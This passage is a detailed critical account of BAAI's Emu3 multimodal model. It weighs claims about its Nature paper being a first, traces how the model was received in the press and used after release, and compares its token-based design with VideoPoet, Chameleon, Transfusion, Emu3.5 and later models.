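Biology and medicine, like weather forecasting, have their own large models, trained on genes and proteins or on scans and patient records. The claim narrowly excludes several Chinese models in these two fields.

A team from Tsinghua and the company BioMap, for example, trained scFoundation, a model of gene activity with 100 million parameters, on data from about 50 million human cells. The paper's title calls it a "large-scale foundation model", but the paper came out in *Nature Methods* in 2024, so the "main journal" condition excludes it.

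AI2BMD, a system for simulating how proteins move, appeared in *Nature* itself in November 2024. Microsoft's researchers in Beijing led the work, and a foreign company's laboratory on the Chinese mainland is hard to classify. But the paper doesn't qualify under Jin's version because Microsoft is a company, and few people would call AI2BMD, a specialised physics tool, a large model.

These examples don't amount to a search. At the rate that Wuhan's library found in mid-2024, about 20 papers a month, Chinese institutions would have led roughly 600 research papers in *Nature* between the weather models and Emu3. A biological or medical model could easily be among them without the words "large model" in its title. To count, it would have to be fairly general and led by a university or institute, but neither condition is unusual in these fields. Jin, Liang and Dong don't mention searching for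 such a model. The claim has no known counterexample on the ordinary definition of a large model, but one may exist.

It is also unclear whether the claim covers Hong Kong, since none of the Chinese newspapers limited it to the mainland. This matters mostly if universities count, because they do much of Hong Kong's AI research. A closer equivalent to BAAI is the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center, which dates only from 2023 and involves several of the city's universities. No known Hong Kong paper would disprove the claim.

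### Peking University's share of the credit

Peking University's own summary credits Huang's team there and leaves out BAAI, which gives the impression that the university led the Emu3 work. If it did, that would be another reason to doubt BAAI's claim.

The evidence that BAAI led the work is much stronger. BAAI staffed the project and released the model under its own name, and the project lead runs one of its research centres. Huang's post at Peking University gives the university a fair reason to celebrate the paper, but little basis for claiming it led the work.

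University press offices write about their own staff, so leaving out the partner is also normal in this kind of announcement. Tsinghua University's *Prof. Wang Jianmin and Assoc. Prof. Long Mingsheng's Published NowcastNet in Nature* (2023) credits NowcastNet to the two professors' team and mentions neither the weather service nor Berkeley, although the paper lists both. Peking University's omission of BAAI is therefore weak evidence of who did the work.

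Still, the two announcements create a problem for anyone who wants to exclude universities from the claim. In the strict sense of "research institution", NowcastNet is not a counterexample, but the claim requires BAAI, rather than Peking University, to have led the work on Emu3. In the broad sense, it doesn't matter which of them led, but NowcastNet is again a possible counterexample. BAAI can use the strict sense because it has a good case for having led, but it can't then also count Peking University's prestige as part of the achievement.

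Dong's phrase "independently completed" is harder to defend. If Huang's team at Peking University contributed as the university describes, two institutions produced the work. Even if everyone involved was working for BAAI at the time, the model relied on material from Sber, Alibaba and OpenAI. Using outside material is ordinary practice, and the phrase probably just means that BAAI ran the project without a corporate partner, which "led by" would describe more accurately.

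### How companies claim a first in Nature

Huawei Cloud's *Prestigious science journal Nature publishes paper about Pangu Weather AI Model* (2023) claims that the Pangu Weather paper was the first in *Nature* written solely by employees of a Chinese technology company. The press release attributes this to Nature Index, a database of research papers from *Nature*'s publisher.

The word "sole" matters because two months earlier *Nature* had published an algorithm for designing mRNA vaccines from a team led by researchers at the Chinese internet company Baidu, with co-authors elsewhere. Huawei's claim is narrow, but anyone can check it by looking at the authors' addresses, and it doesn't depend on how "large model" is defined. The newspapers' claim for BAAI would have been easier to assess if it had been as precise and had come with a source.

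Weina Intelligence (维纳智能), a Hong Kong start-up that uses language models to generate training data, made a much weaker claim in July 2026. Its founder, Liu Qifeng, announced in *维纳智能* (Liu 柳崎峰, 2026), an article on the technology site TMTPost, that the company was the first Chinese "data-generation" company to publish in a "Nature journal" (Nature期刊), and the fourth in the world.

The paper is in *Nature Communications*, as Liu acknowledges. It describes a model that helps surgeons decide whether to remove all or only part of a cancerous kidney. The model uses scans and clinical data to estimate the risk that the other kidney will decline quickly after the cancerous one is completely removed. The team trained and tested it on 1,621 patients from 15 medical centres. In tests at outside hospitals, it scored between 0.79 and 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is a useful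 result. Weina handled the AI, while Sun Yat-sen University's cancer hospital and other institutions handled the medicine.

Liu's "first" has little to do with any of this. "Data-generation company" describes Weina's business, while the paper is about predicting kidney function. The comparison also covers 74,145 papers published in 60 journals over three years, rather than *Nature* alone. Being first or fourth doesn't mean much when the category is that small and the comparison includes that many journals.

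Liu also names DeepSeek and ModelBest as large-model companies that have published in "Nature journals". The loose phrase equates the two, but DeepSeek's R1 paper was in *Nature*, while ModelBest's, on a multimodal model small enough to run on a phone, was in *Nature Communications* in 2025. BAAI's claim is better than Weina's because its paper is in the main journal and is about the model itself.

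Later Chinese large-model papers in *Nature* would show whether Emu3 was an isolated success. In June 2026, Dong still described Emu3 as the second such paper and mentioned no third. Liu's list a month later covers only companies and leaves out BAAI. Neither was surveying the journal, so there may well have been other such papers by then.

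## Reception in China and abroad

BAAI released Emu3 as a preprint and open model in autumn 2024, and *Nature* published the article in January 2026. After the 2024 release, people with no connection to BAAI argued about whether the work was new. Nearly all the coverage of the *Nature* article was Chinese, and most of it relied on statements by BAAI's own leaders.

### The preprint's first readers

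Hugging Face, the site where BAAI posted the model, runs a daily list of new AI papers that its users vote on. A user called AK submitted *Emu3* on 30 September 2024, three days after the preprint came out, and it took first place for the day. The ranking is a decent measure of attention among people who follow AI research closely, but weak evidence of quality, since most voters will have read the abstract at most and papers compete only with others from the same day.

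Two comments under the paper disagree about how new Emu3 was. One reader called it "the most important research in months" and credited Emu3 with being the first model to get video generation right without diffusion. Another saw no significant difference from VideoPoet, Google's token-predicting video model of 2023. This reader understood BAAI to be citing two differences: Emu3 has no second stage that enlarges the picture, and it doesn't rely on a separately trained network to read the prompt. Both seemed superficial to the reader, who thought the real difference was in the tokenizers and wanted BAAI to discuss its choice of tokenizer.

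The second comment is more useful because its writer names an earlier system and specifies exactly where it overlaps with Emu3. If this is right, the first reader's claim about video is wrong. The comment covers only video generation, though, not Emu3's ability to answer questions about pictures.

A week later the preprint reached a much wider audience through *Import AI*, a newsletter about AI research by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. In issue 386, published on 7 October, Clark (2024) summed up the work in a headline as China doing "the simplest thing". "There isn't any particular magic to Emu3," Clark wrote. Clark thought the model notable because BAAI had left out the usual architectural tricks and still got output "of compelling quality". The same item quotes BAAI's own claim that Emu3 has "significant potential for scaling".

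Clark also expected people to add other kinds of data in the same way, such as sound, radar and 3D scans. BAAI and its collaborators did something similar with robot movements in 2025. Brainμ 1.0 followed in 2026 and turns brain recordings from humans, macaques and mice into tokens, according to Guo Bohao (郭博昊, 2026) in the *Securities Times*. Clark did not list robot movements or brain recordings, but his forecast about the method has held up well so far.

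Clark didn't test the model and summarised the preprint without questioning its scores. The item is still the best evidence of how an informed outsider saw Emu3 at the time, because Clark had no stake in BAAI's success and wrote two weeks before the formal launch, so the press release can't have influenced the judgement.

### The launch in October 2024

The press coverage of the launch on 21 October is much less independent. Xinhua's *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024) takes almost everything from BAAI's press release. It quotes Wang Zhongyuan as saying that Emu3 delivered "state-of-the-art performance across multimodal tasks". That claim was too strong for video, where four models rank ahead of Emu3 in the preprint's table. CGTN (2024), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, ran nearly the same text.

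Xinhua does cite outside opinion, from unnamed "technology practitioners" who said there was a new opportunity to explore multimodality through a unified architecture, without combining diffusion models and language models. Two days later, in the state-run China Daily article *Beijing Academy of AI unveils next-gen multimodal model Emu3*, Du (2024) attributed the same point, in much the same words, to "industry experts". Both reporters more likely translated the statement from material BAAI had supplied than heard it separately from two groups of experts. If so, the opinion was not independent of BAAI. Du also repeated the sentence about state-of-the-art performance, this time without attributing it to Wang.

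Chinese technology sites show the same pattern. Mengchen's article for QbitAI (梦晨, 2024) opens by saying that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, had often argued that good enough next-token prediction could help people reach general intelligence. An article by Synced (机器之心, 2024), a rival site, opens with the same sentence and makes the same comparisons with SDXL, LLaVA-1.6 and Open-Sora. Synced marked its version as "released" (发布), a label that Chinese technology sites often put on articles that come from the organisation they cover.

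The comparisons in these articles match the preprint, but the articles do not mention that Emu3 effectively tied with LLaVA-1.6 or that Kling and Gen-3 scored higher on video.

Science and Technology Daily did its own interview, but with Wang, and the rest of its report also relies on BAAI's account. Jiang was more careful in the South China Morning Post than the mainland press. Jiang attributes the performance claims to BAAI, says that Emu3 beats SDXL only on "some tasks", and mentions Chinese developers' limited access to advanced chips and capital. The article also quotes Wang calling Emu3 BAAI's "largest technological contribution in recent years", a strong claim given that the institute also developed WuDao.

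Jiang described BAAI as among the first Chinese organisations to launch a multimodal model, but this is doubtful. The Institute of Automation released Zidong Taichu in 2021, and Alibaba released Qwen-VL in 2023. The claim is easier to defend if "multimodal" means a model that both understands and generates video, which few developers had attempted with a single network.

None of these launch reports quotes a named researcher from outside BAAI. This is common for product launches in any country, since a reporter with a few hours to write can't easily find someone who has tried the model. But the preprint and the weights had been public for more than three weeks, and some commenters on Hugging Face had evidently read the paper.

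### The article in China, 2026

Peking University quickly celebrated the paper in an announcement of 31 January, which calls Emu3 a "multimodal AI breakthrough" that "rivals advanced specialized systems". The launch coverage had used the stronger verb "outperforms". The university presented the paper as the first of four that its researchers had just published in *Nature*.

Wuhan University's *2026年中国内地学者CNS发文报道(一)* (2026), the first instalment of its library's tally for 2026, credits each paper to the institution listed first in the authors' addresses. It credits three of the papers on Peking University's list to other institutions: the Emu3 paper to BAAI, the flexible AI chip to Tsinghua, and the quantum processor experiment to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The fourth paper on the list is about a protein that transports bile acids. The tally includes two papers on that protein and credits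 neither to Peking University.

By this count, Peking University led none of the four papers. Its announcement is best read as a list of papers its researchers contributed substantially to. The count is also further evidence that BAAI led the Emu3 work, because the librarians had no stake in the result.

Jin's article in *Guangming Daily*, a Communist Party newspaper, is the fullest account in the national press. Jin quotes Huang Tiejun at length, along with unnamed members of the team and *Nature*'s editors, but no scientist unconnected to the paper. The headline describes Emu3 as a "general-purpose brain" built by Chinese scientists. Huang told Jin that the work had, for the first time, systematically connected understanding and generation within one simple, unified approach. At the end of the article, he went further and said that humanity had now mastered a way to make different kinds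 of intelligence emerge within one system.

These claims are much larger than those BAAI made at the launch, when Wang spoke of "broad technical prospects" for multimodal general intelligence. Publication in *Nature* may help explain the change, because the journal's name makes it easier for newspapers to print an author's bold statements, even though reviewers have no say over them.

For readers of the trade press, the paper was another sign that Chinese AI was doing well. Zhidx covered it as a technical success and exaggerated the video results. The *Securities Times* mentioned it in a February report on AI shares that investors were buying with borrowed money, although BAAI itself has no shares for investors to buy.

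The most searching piece was an interview with Huang in *The Intellectual*, a Chinese science publication, which Geopolitechs later translated. The interviewer asked whether work that nobody can explain counts as rigorous science, why BAAI had sent an engineering project to *Nature*, and what "an experimental path", as the interviewer called it, still lacked. Huang dismissed the demand for an explanation of how models work as a "typical bookish mindset" and said that general intelligence already existed "to a certain extent". It helps that the interviewer raised these objections, but Huang got the last word on each, and a diffusion researcher would probably have contested Huang's claim that diffusion can't capture the relationships in language. Researchers were already building diffusion language models by then.

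### BAAI's own use of the publication

The *Nature* paper was already in the background by BAAI's annual conference in June 2026, where the institute's main news was Physis, which it announced as the world's first general-purpose "world foundation model". Guo's report on the opening day discusses Emu3.5 without mentioning *Nature*. BestHub, an English-language site for developers, mentions the publication in its summary of the conference but links it to Emu3.5. The *Nature* article is about Emu3, the 2024 model, as Huang had said in the spring.

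Wang used the paper more directly in his briefing for reporters that month, in effect as a credential for BAAI's next project. He said the paper represented academic recognition of BAAI's technical route. In Dong's account, this statement comes just after a description of Emu3 as a "native multimodal world model" and in the middle of a case for BAAI's new work on world models.

That use of it is a little awkward, because Wang told the same reporters that "video generation does not equal a world model". He said a true world model has to predict a scene's next physical state, get the physics right, and trace the consequences of actions. A video generator can produce physically impossible scenes, such as a herd of flying pigs. By this standard the original Emu3 wasn't a world model, though BAAI had launched it as one in 2024. When a reporter asked how the older idea differed from the new one,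 Wang acknowledged that the first Emu models had combined only text, images and video, not sound or actions, and called the new work both a continuation and an extension.

Wang's word "recognition" is also broader than the evidence supports. *Nature*'s editors and a few reviewers approved the paper, which is real recognition from a demanding journal. Recognition by the academic world would show up in other ways, such as unconnected researchers building on the approach or saying publicly that it had persuaded them. The Chinese coverage contains no such statement. Some researchers may have been persuaded, but reporters didn't look for them.

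### Abroad, and the comparison with DeepSeek-R1

Outside China, the article attracted little attention. Two English-language web searches, one of them naming the South China Morning Post, found no report on it by an international news organisation. Search indexes miss many articles behind paywalls and most of what researchers write on social media, so there may be coverage the searches did not find. The only foreign newsletter found was Geopolitechs, whose piece consists of the Chinese interview and a short introduction. Clark's newsletter might be expected to carry a follow-up, but the headline of its 9 February issue, *Import AI 444* (Clark, 2026), lists three other topics, including Huawei's use of AI to write low-level software for chips, though the issue may mention the article further down.

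DeepSeek-R1 had a very different reception. DeepSeek released the model on 20 January 2025, and *Nature*'s news team reported on it within three days. Elizabeth Gibney (吉布尼, 2025), whose report also circulates in Chinese as *中国廉价、开放的人工智能模型DeepSeek让科学家们兴奋不已*, quoted outside researchers, including Mario Krenn of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light in Germany, who found R1's openness remarkable. He said that an experiment that cost more than £300 with OpenAI's o1 cost less than $10 with R1.

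Three weeks later *Nature* published a news feature by Conroy and Mallapaty (2025), *How China created AI model DeepSeek and shocked the world*. By then DeepSeek's free app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value in a single day. The peer-reviewed paper appeared that September and drew another round of coverage, in which two of the reviewers openly discussed their doubts.

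Several things could explain the difference. It helped that DeepSeek's paper contained something new to report, the cost of training R1, and that R1 was the best-known large model to have gone through peer review. The additions to the Emu3 paper, such as the robot test, were of interest mainly to specialists. Interested researchers had also already read Emu3's preprint, which came out 16 months earlier. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because far more people had read R1's preprint and journalists still covered the R1 paper when it came out.

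The model's age better explains the limited foreign coverage, but not fully. BAAI had released *Emu3.5* on 30 October 2025, three months before the article, after training it on more than 10 trillion tokens. Google and OpenAI had also released video models that generate sound. A journalist who looked up Emu3 in January 2026 would have found five-second silent clips and comparisons with image models from 2023. But if age were the main reason, foreign newspapers should have covered Emu3 eagerly in 2024, when it was new, and there is little sign that they did. Clark's few paragraphs are the most substantial foreign comment from that period, and the South China Morning Post is a Hong Kong newspaper that routinely covers Chinese technology companies.

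Emu3 probably got less attention than DeepSeek mainly because it was a research result rather than a product. Anyone with a phone could try DeepSeek's chatbot, and investors could see its low price as a threat to American companies. Emu3 had no app for the general public. Running it required an expensive processor and some programming skill, and the pictures it produced were roughly as good as those from existing free tools. The interesting part was its method, which is difficult to explain in a headline.

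Comparing Emu3 with R1 is also unfair. *Nature* published 244 research articles and reviews in January and February 2026, by Wuhan University's count, and institutions in mainland China led 44 of them. Few of the 244 can have made international news. The 44 include other work on AI, such as a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that diagnoses rare diseases and shows its reasoning. *Nature* papers normally get little coverage abroad, so this doesn't reflect poorly on Emu3.

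### Use of the released model

Because BAAI released Emu3's weights, what people did with the model is another measure of its reception. Hugging Face added support for Emu3 to its Transformers library in January 2025, so programmers could load it with the same commands as hundreds of other models. Adding a model takes work, and the library's maintainers tend to choose ones they expect people to use.

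A July 2026 copy of the preprint's Hugging Face page, made almost two years after the release, also shows that eight models, seven demonstration apps and no datasets on the site linked to the preprint. Another 26 users or groups had added the paper to a collection, which works like a public reading list. BAAI itself released four models in 2024. If all four are among the eight, other people released at most four, and some of those may be the same weights in a different format.

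These are small numbers for a paper that once topped the daily list. They are also certainly too low, since the site counts only models whose pages link to the paper, and many researchers never upload what they build. UniVLA, the robot model that starts from Emu3's weights, is the clearest example of substantial work built on the release, but Xinlong Wang is one of its authors. Other researchers have used Emu3 mostly for comparison, listing it beside Meta's Chameleon as a model that relies on next-token prediction throughout.

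Leiphone's reported total of more than a billion downloads covers all of BAAI's open models, so it can't be used to judge demand for Emu3. Much of the total probably comes from BGE, a family of small models that convert text into numbers for search engines. Companies build BGE into software that may download it again each time a new server starts. Emu3-Chat is a 34-gigabyte file that few people would download casually.

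A copy of BAAI's models in the United States calls for similar caution. Unity, a computing cluster that the University of Massachusetts runs for researchers, stores a set of them, and the catalogue entry, UMass Unity's *BAAI*, lists the Emu3 preprint as the work to cite. The cluster's staff downloaded the set on 19 December 2025, so someone at an American university considered BAAI's work worth keeping nine months after Washington put the institute on the Entity List. Being on the list doesn't stop Americans from downloading what BAAI publishes. But the entry covers BAAI's models in general, and the researchers who use the set may well want BGE rather than Emu3.

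## How original the idea was and how it has held up

BAAI's claim to originality rests on combining several features. The team trained one transformer from scratch on text, image and video tokens, and the same design could produce all three by predicting the next token. It needed no diffusion model, pretrained language model or CLIP-type image encoder. The team trained only the vision tokenizer separately, starting from another company's weights.

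Most of these features already existed in one model or another. Emu3 was new in combining them, and to do so BAAI had to change its approach considerably from its earlier models.

### Emu, VideoPoet and Chameleon

The first model in the series, which BAAI described in *Emu* (2023), joined three existing networks. A CLIP-type encoder read the pictures, Meta's LLaMA language model did the predicting, and Stable Diffusion drew the result. LLaMA did predict the next element in a sequence, but for pictures that element was a list of continuous numbers, not a token. The penalty was the squared difference between the predicted list û and the real one *u*:

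$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = \lVert \hat{u} - u \rVert^2$$

A model trained with a squared penalty scores best by predicting the average of everything that could come next, which is a well-known drawback. If a cup is equally likely to be red or blue, it predicts purple. A model that predicts tokens can give red and blue 50 per cent each and then pick one. Diffusion also avoids the problem, because it starts from random noise and ends with one definite picture.

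In July 2023 the Emu team wrote that generating a picture piece by piece in rows was "counter-intuitive and has not demonstrated satisfactory performance". Emu3 generates images this way. BAAI changed its mind within about a year, so its 2024 decision to use the method looks like a gamble rather than the continuation of an old plan.

*Generative Multimodal Models are In-Context Learners* (Sun, Cui and colleagues, December 2023) introduced Emu2, which had 37 billion parameters. It kept the same three-part structure, with a larger LLaMA and with SDXL as the decoder. Emu2 represented a picture with just 64 lists of numbers and SDXL supplied the detail, whereas Emu3's transformer chooses all 4,096 codes itself.

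Google's *VideoPoet* is much closer to Emu3. Kondratyuk, Yu and colleagues (2023) turned video, images and sound into tokens and trained one transformer to predict them. They encoded text with T5 XL, a pretrained language encoder that they left unchanged, because pretrained text representations generally worked better than learning text from scratch. The model could in principle produce text, but they didn't test this.

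VideoPoet generated small clips and enlarged them with a second network. A clip of 17 frames at 896 by 512 pixels would have needed 35,840 tokens, which Kondratyuk and colleagues considered highly impractical to generate one by one. Emu3 generates more than three times as many for five seconds of video. The Hugging Face commenter who called the differences from VideoPoet superficial was therefore a little harsh. Emu3 also learned language and video together and could answer questions in words, though it doesn't handle sound, as VideoPoet did.

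Meta's Chameleon is the closest predecessor for text and still images, since it trains a single transformer on mixed sequences of text and image tokens. *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, August 2024), released a month before the Emu3 preprint, called this the prominent open method for building one model that generates both text and images.

| | Emu | Emu2 | VideoPoet | Chameleon | Emu3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
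| Form of pictures in the transformer | Continuous numbers | Continuous numbers | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Writes text | Yes | Yes | Untested | Yes | Yes |
| Generates video | No | Yes, by diffusion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pretrained language network | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | T5 XL | None | None |
| CLIP-type encoder | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Diffusion model | Stable Diffusion | SDXL | No | No | No |

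Emu3 went beyond Chameleon by adding video and producing better images. It scored 0.54 on GenEval with the original prompts, against Chameleon's 0.39. The *Emu3* preprint similarly presents its novelty as an improvement on earlier attempts, which it says either relied on diffusion or fell short of specialised models. It does not claim that the idea of using tokens for everything was new.

Emu3 is therefore more original as a demonstration than as an idea. The demonstration still has value because in early 2024 a sensible researcher could have doubted that the combination would work, and someone had to fund the experiment to find out.

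### Huang's larger claim

In the interview that Geopolitechs translated, Huang goes much further, saying that next-token prediction suits every kind of data and that BAAI regards it as the only universal path. He says diffusion makes realistic pictures but belongs to the "relatively narrow domain of image generation".

Emu3's success doesn't by itself show that other methods fail. On the robot test that Huang cites, diffusion models have since matched a robot model built on Emu3. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that train both kinds of model on the same data with the same computing power. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had published one such experiment before Emu3 came out.

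Their design, Transfusion, uses a single transformer with two penalties. Text gets the usual next-token loss, while pictures get a diffusion loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Here *ε* is the noise the team added to a picture, *x*~t~ is the noisy picture at step *t*, *c* is the preceding text, and *ε*~θ~ is the model's estimate of the noise. The number λ balances the two losses. When the trained model reaches a point where a picture should begin, it stops generating text, starts with noise across the whole picture, removes that noise over many steps, and then resumes the text.

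Zhou and colleagues compared Transfusion with Chameleon's recipe. To keep the comparison fair, they trained both image compressors on the same data with the same architecture, except that Chameleon's rounded its output to discrete codes. Transfusion beat Chameleon at generating pictures from text with less than a third of the computing power. To match Chameleon, it needed about 22 per cent of the computing power for describing pictures and 50 to 60 per cent for plain text.

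This result weakens Huang's case but doesn't settle the question. Chameleon also made several changes to the transformer to keep training stable, and those may account for part of the gap. A better tokenizer could narrow it too. The experiment shows that one way of using tokens was inefficient in 2024.

With the original prompts, Emu3 scored 0.54 on GenEval, well below Transfusion's 0.63. The Emu3 preprint's claim that Emu3 "significantly outperforms" Transfusion is based on a score of 0.66, which Emu3 achieved with prompts that GPT-4V had expanded. Transfusion also did better on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, scoring 6.8 to Emu3's 12.8, where lower is better.

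### Emu3.5 and the return of diffusion

BAAI followed Emu3 with a larger model, *Emu3.5*, in October 2025. It has 34.1 billion parameters, four times as many as Emu3, and BAAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. More than half of the training data came from internet videos, which were represented as still frames alternating with transcripts of the speech. The video collection contains about 63 million videos averaging six and a half minutes each, or roughly 790 years of footage.

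The new tokenizer covers blocks of 16 by 16 pixels instead of 8 by 8, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096. Each token is one of 131,072 codes and carries 17 bits, so the picture takes about 2,200 bytes, compared with 7,680 in Emu3. BAAI still reports better reconstructions, so the tokenizer must be using its bits much more efficiently.

Emu3.5 scored far higher than Emu3, rising from 0.66 to 0.86 on GenEval and from 80.6 to 88.3 on DPG-Bench. It matched OpenAI's GPT Image 1 on TIIF-Bench, which tests whether a model follows complicated instructions. On a test of rendering English text in images, it got 91 per cent of words right, compared with 86 per cent for GPT Image 1 and 74 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Those two models were among the strongest image models of 2025, and much stronger than SDXL, which Emu3 had been compared with.

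BAAI also had ChatGPT judge Emu3.5 against Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on longer tasks. Emu3.5 won 49 per cent of the comparisons on illustrated stories and lost 41 per cent. It won 66 per cent of those on exploring an imaginary place step by step. This evidence is weaker because some of the test scenes came from the same collection that BAAI used to build its training data.

Emu3.5 is good evidence that a model can predict picture tokens and compete with the best. It is poor evidence for the purity of the approach, because BAAI gave up several of the features that had set Emu3 apart:

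- It started the transformer from Qwen3, Alibaba's language model, instead of training from scratch.
- It trained the tokenizer partly to imitate SigLIP, a Google encoder that does the same job as CLIP.
- It offered an optional diffusion decoder for pictures, built from Stable Diffusion 3.5.
- It used another diffusion model, built from Alibaba's Wan2.2, to make continuous video.

Emu3.5's change to video generation matters most for the claim to originality, because the video result was the most novel part of Emu3. Emu3 predicted every group of frames as tokens, whereas Emu3.5 predicts the tokens of a few key frames and uses a diffusion model to fill in the motion between them.

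Diffusion improved BAAI's picture decoder. In a test of reconstructed pictures containing text, 42 per cent of the text was readable with the ordinary decoder and 51 per cent with the diffusion decoder. Both decoders worked from the same tokens, so diffusion made better use of the information the tokens retained. But nearly half the text was still lost, which shows how much information a tokenizer discards.

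The improvement over Emu3 also does not show the effect of scale alone, because BAAI changed the model size, data, tokenizer and starting weights together and added a large round of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning directly rewarded legible lettering, which probably helps explain the results on lettering tests.

### The cost of one token at a time

Emu3.5 has to predict 4,096 tokens, one after another, to make a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image. According to its model card, this may take several minutes.

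BAAI's timings show that larger models make this worse:

| Model and method | Picture tokens | Time, basic software | Time, optimised software | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, one token at a time | 8,100 | 260 s | 68 s | 80.60 |
| Emu3.5, one token at a time | 4,096 | 512 s | 120 s | 88.26 |
| Emu3.5, in parallel | 4,096 | 22 s | 10 s | 87.46 |

With the basic software, Emu3 takes about 0.03 seconds per token and Emu3.5 takes 0.125, roughly four times as long for a model four times the size. The new tokenizer halved the number of tokens, even for a larger picture, but each picture still takes longer to generate because the transformer is bigger.

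BAAI's solution is called Discrete Diffusion Adaptation, or DiDA. Ordinary next-token prediction splits the probability of a picture *x*, given a prompt *c*, into one factor per token:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{4096} p(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

DiDA instead starts with a complete grid of noisy codes and revises the whole grid several times. In the usual form of discrete diffusion, one revision looks like this:

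$$p(x^{\text{new}} \mid x^{\text{old}}, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{4096} p(x_i^{\text{new}} \mid x^{\text{old}}, c)$$

Every factor depends only on the old grid, so the model can compute all 4,096 at once. But when it chooses two neighbouring codes in the same revision, it can't base either choice on the other's new value, so one code may suit a red cup and the other a blue one. Later revisions can correct such clashes, which is why one pass isn't enough.

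BAAI taught the model this by giving it two copies of each training picture, one clean and one noisy. The noisy tokens could draw on the text and clean pictures before them and on all the other noisy tokens in the same picture, while the clean tokens and the text could still use only what came earlier. Much of the training material came from the model's own output, and BAAI needed only a few billion tokens on top of the original 13 trillion.

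The advertised speed-up of about 20 times is accurate for the basic software, where the time fell from 512 seconds to 22, but the speed-up with the optimised software is 12 times. Quality barely changed. The GenEval score stayed at 0.86, DPG-Bench fell by less than a point, and the score on a picture-editing test fell from 7.59 to 7.56.

With DiDA (Discrete Diffusion Adaptation) switched on, Emu3.5 is no longer a pure next-token model. The same network still processes all the tokens and writes text one token at a time, but it generates images by diffusion. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan et al., 2026) lists Emu3.5 among recent models that incorporate diffusion and puts earlier token-based models in a separate group.

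This partly fits Huang's view, since he grants that diffusion is excellent for pictures. It is harder to reconcile with his statement that BAAI's experiments had succeeded "without diffusion models or hybrid architectures". That was true of Emu3's transformer, but Emu3's successor needed a hybrid to be fast enough for everyday use.

Outsiders could not easily check the speed-up because the models BAAI released generate one token at a time. In a copy of the model card from August 2026, BAAI still asked users to "stay tuned" for the accelerated version. In November 2025, it had released other software that made generation four to five times faster without changing the method. Part of the slowness is therefore an engineering problem that can be solved without giving up pure next-token prediction.

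### Other models built on tokens

*LongCat-Next* (March 2026), by a team at the Chinese company Meituan, took up the token approach. It describes a model that turns text, pictures and sound into tokens and trains on all of them with a single next-token objective. The model has 68.5 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion of them at a time, and was trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. It beat a Qwen3-VL model of similar active size at understanding pictures and competed with FLUX-dev, a strong diffusion model, at generating them.

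Meituan's main change was to use several codes for each position in a picture. The first code gives a rough match, the second describes the error left by the first, and so on. If *z* is the original list of numbers and *e*~1~, *e*~2~, … are the entries the tokenizer chooses, then

$$z \approx e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_L.$$

Choosing one code from each of four lists of 1,000 gives a trillion possible combinations, but the tokenizer stores only 4,000 entries. A small extra network predicts all the codes for a position, so the main transformer still takes only one step per position.

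Meituan's LongCat-Next supports Huang's prediction that companies would invest once someone had shown that the approach worked. Meituan was an early member of BAAI, so it isn't a complete outsider, but it had its own model and money to risk. It also departed from Emu3's pure approach in much the same way as BAAI had. Its team started with a language model it already had and built the tokenizer around an image encoder already aligned with language.

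*LongCat-Next* reports "widespread doubt" in the field about whether discrete picture tokens can perform well at both understanding and generation. The paper appeared 18 months after the Emu3 preprint and two months after the *Nature* article, so neither had settled the question among specialists.

*UniWeTok* (2026) uses a much larger vocabulary. Its tokenizer has a codebook of 2^128^ possible entries, or about 3 followed by 38 zeros. No computer could store a list that long, but none is needed because each entry is a string of 128 yes-or-no values. Emu3's tokens carry 15 such values. A token with 128 can preserve far more of the picture, but a transformer can't give each possible entry its own probability, as Emu3 does, so it has to predict the token in smaller parts. The developers also used SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP, as a teacher model for the tokenizer.

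These models keep the idea that a transformer can treat a picture as a kind of text. But all three teams brought back CLIP-type encoders in some form, so the models offer less support for the idea that a transformer can do this without them.

### Mixed designs since Emu3

Other groups kept next-token prediction for words and used diffusion for pictures. *Show-o* (2024), for example, converted both text and pictures into discrete tokens and combined next-token prediction with diffusion in a single transformer. Its successor, *Show-o2* (Xie, Yang and Shou, 2025), moved further from tokens by replacing the picture tokens with continuous numbers. It starts from a language model and generates images and video by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns the direction from noise to a finished picture.

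The study by Tong and colleagues, from Meta and New York University, is more informative because they trained their models from scratch, so the models' abilities can't have come from an older language model. Their standard model has 2.3 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, half text and half visual or mixed data. It uses next-token prediction for text and flow matching for images.

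Tong and colleagues' results support one part of Huang's argument. A single transformer learned text and vision together, with very little conflict between the two, and adding video without captions did not harm its English. They traced most of the small loss in language ability to picture captions, which differ from ordinary web text. At the largest computing budget they compared, the combined model slightly outperformed a text-only model on text and a picture-only model on pictures.

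The same results count against Huang's view of diffusion. He argues that a general system shouldn't need a separate architecture for every kind of data, but the models in this study use one main network with two losses. They could also predict what a camera would see after a movement written as ordinary text. This ability came mostly from general training, especially on video, and required little specialised navigation data. Huang presents the extension to actions as proof of a "universal logic" in next-token prediction, but a model that used diffusion for vision learned something similar.

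Autoregression and diffusion can also be combined, because a model can use diffusion to produce the next part of a sequence. Tong and colleagues' model predicts each video frame from the previous ones and uses diffusion within the frame. Huang's broad argument that intelligence is using the past to predict the future applies equally well to such a model, so it gives no reason to prefer discrete tokens.

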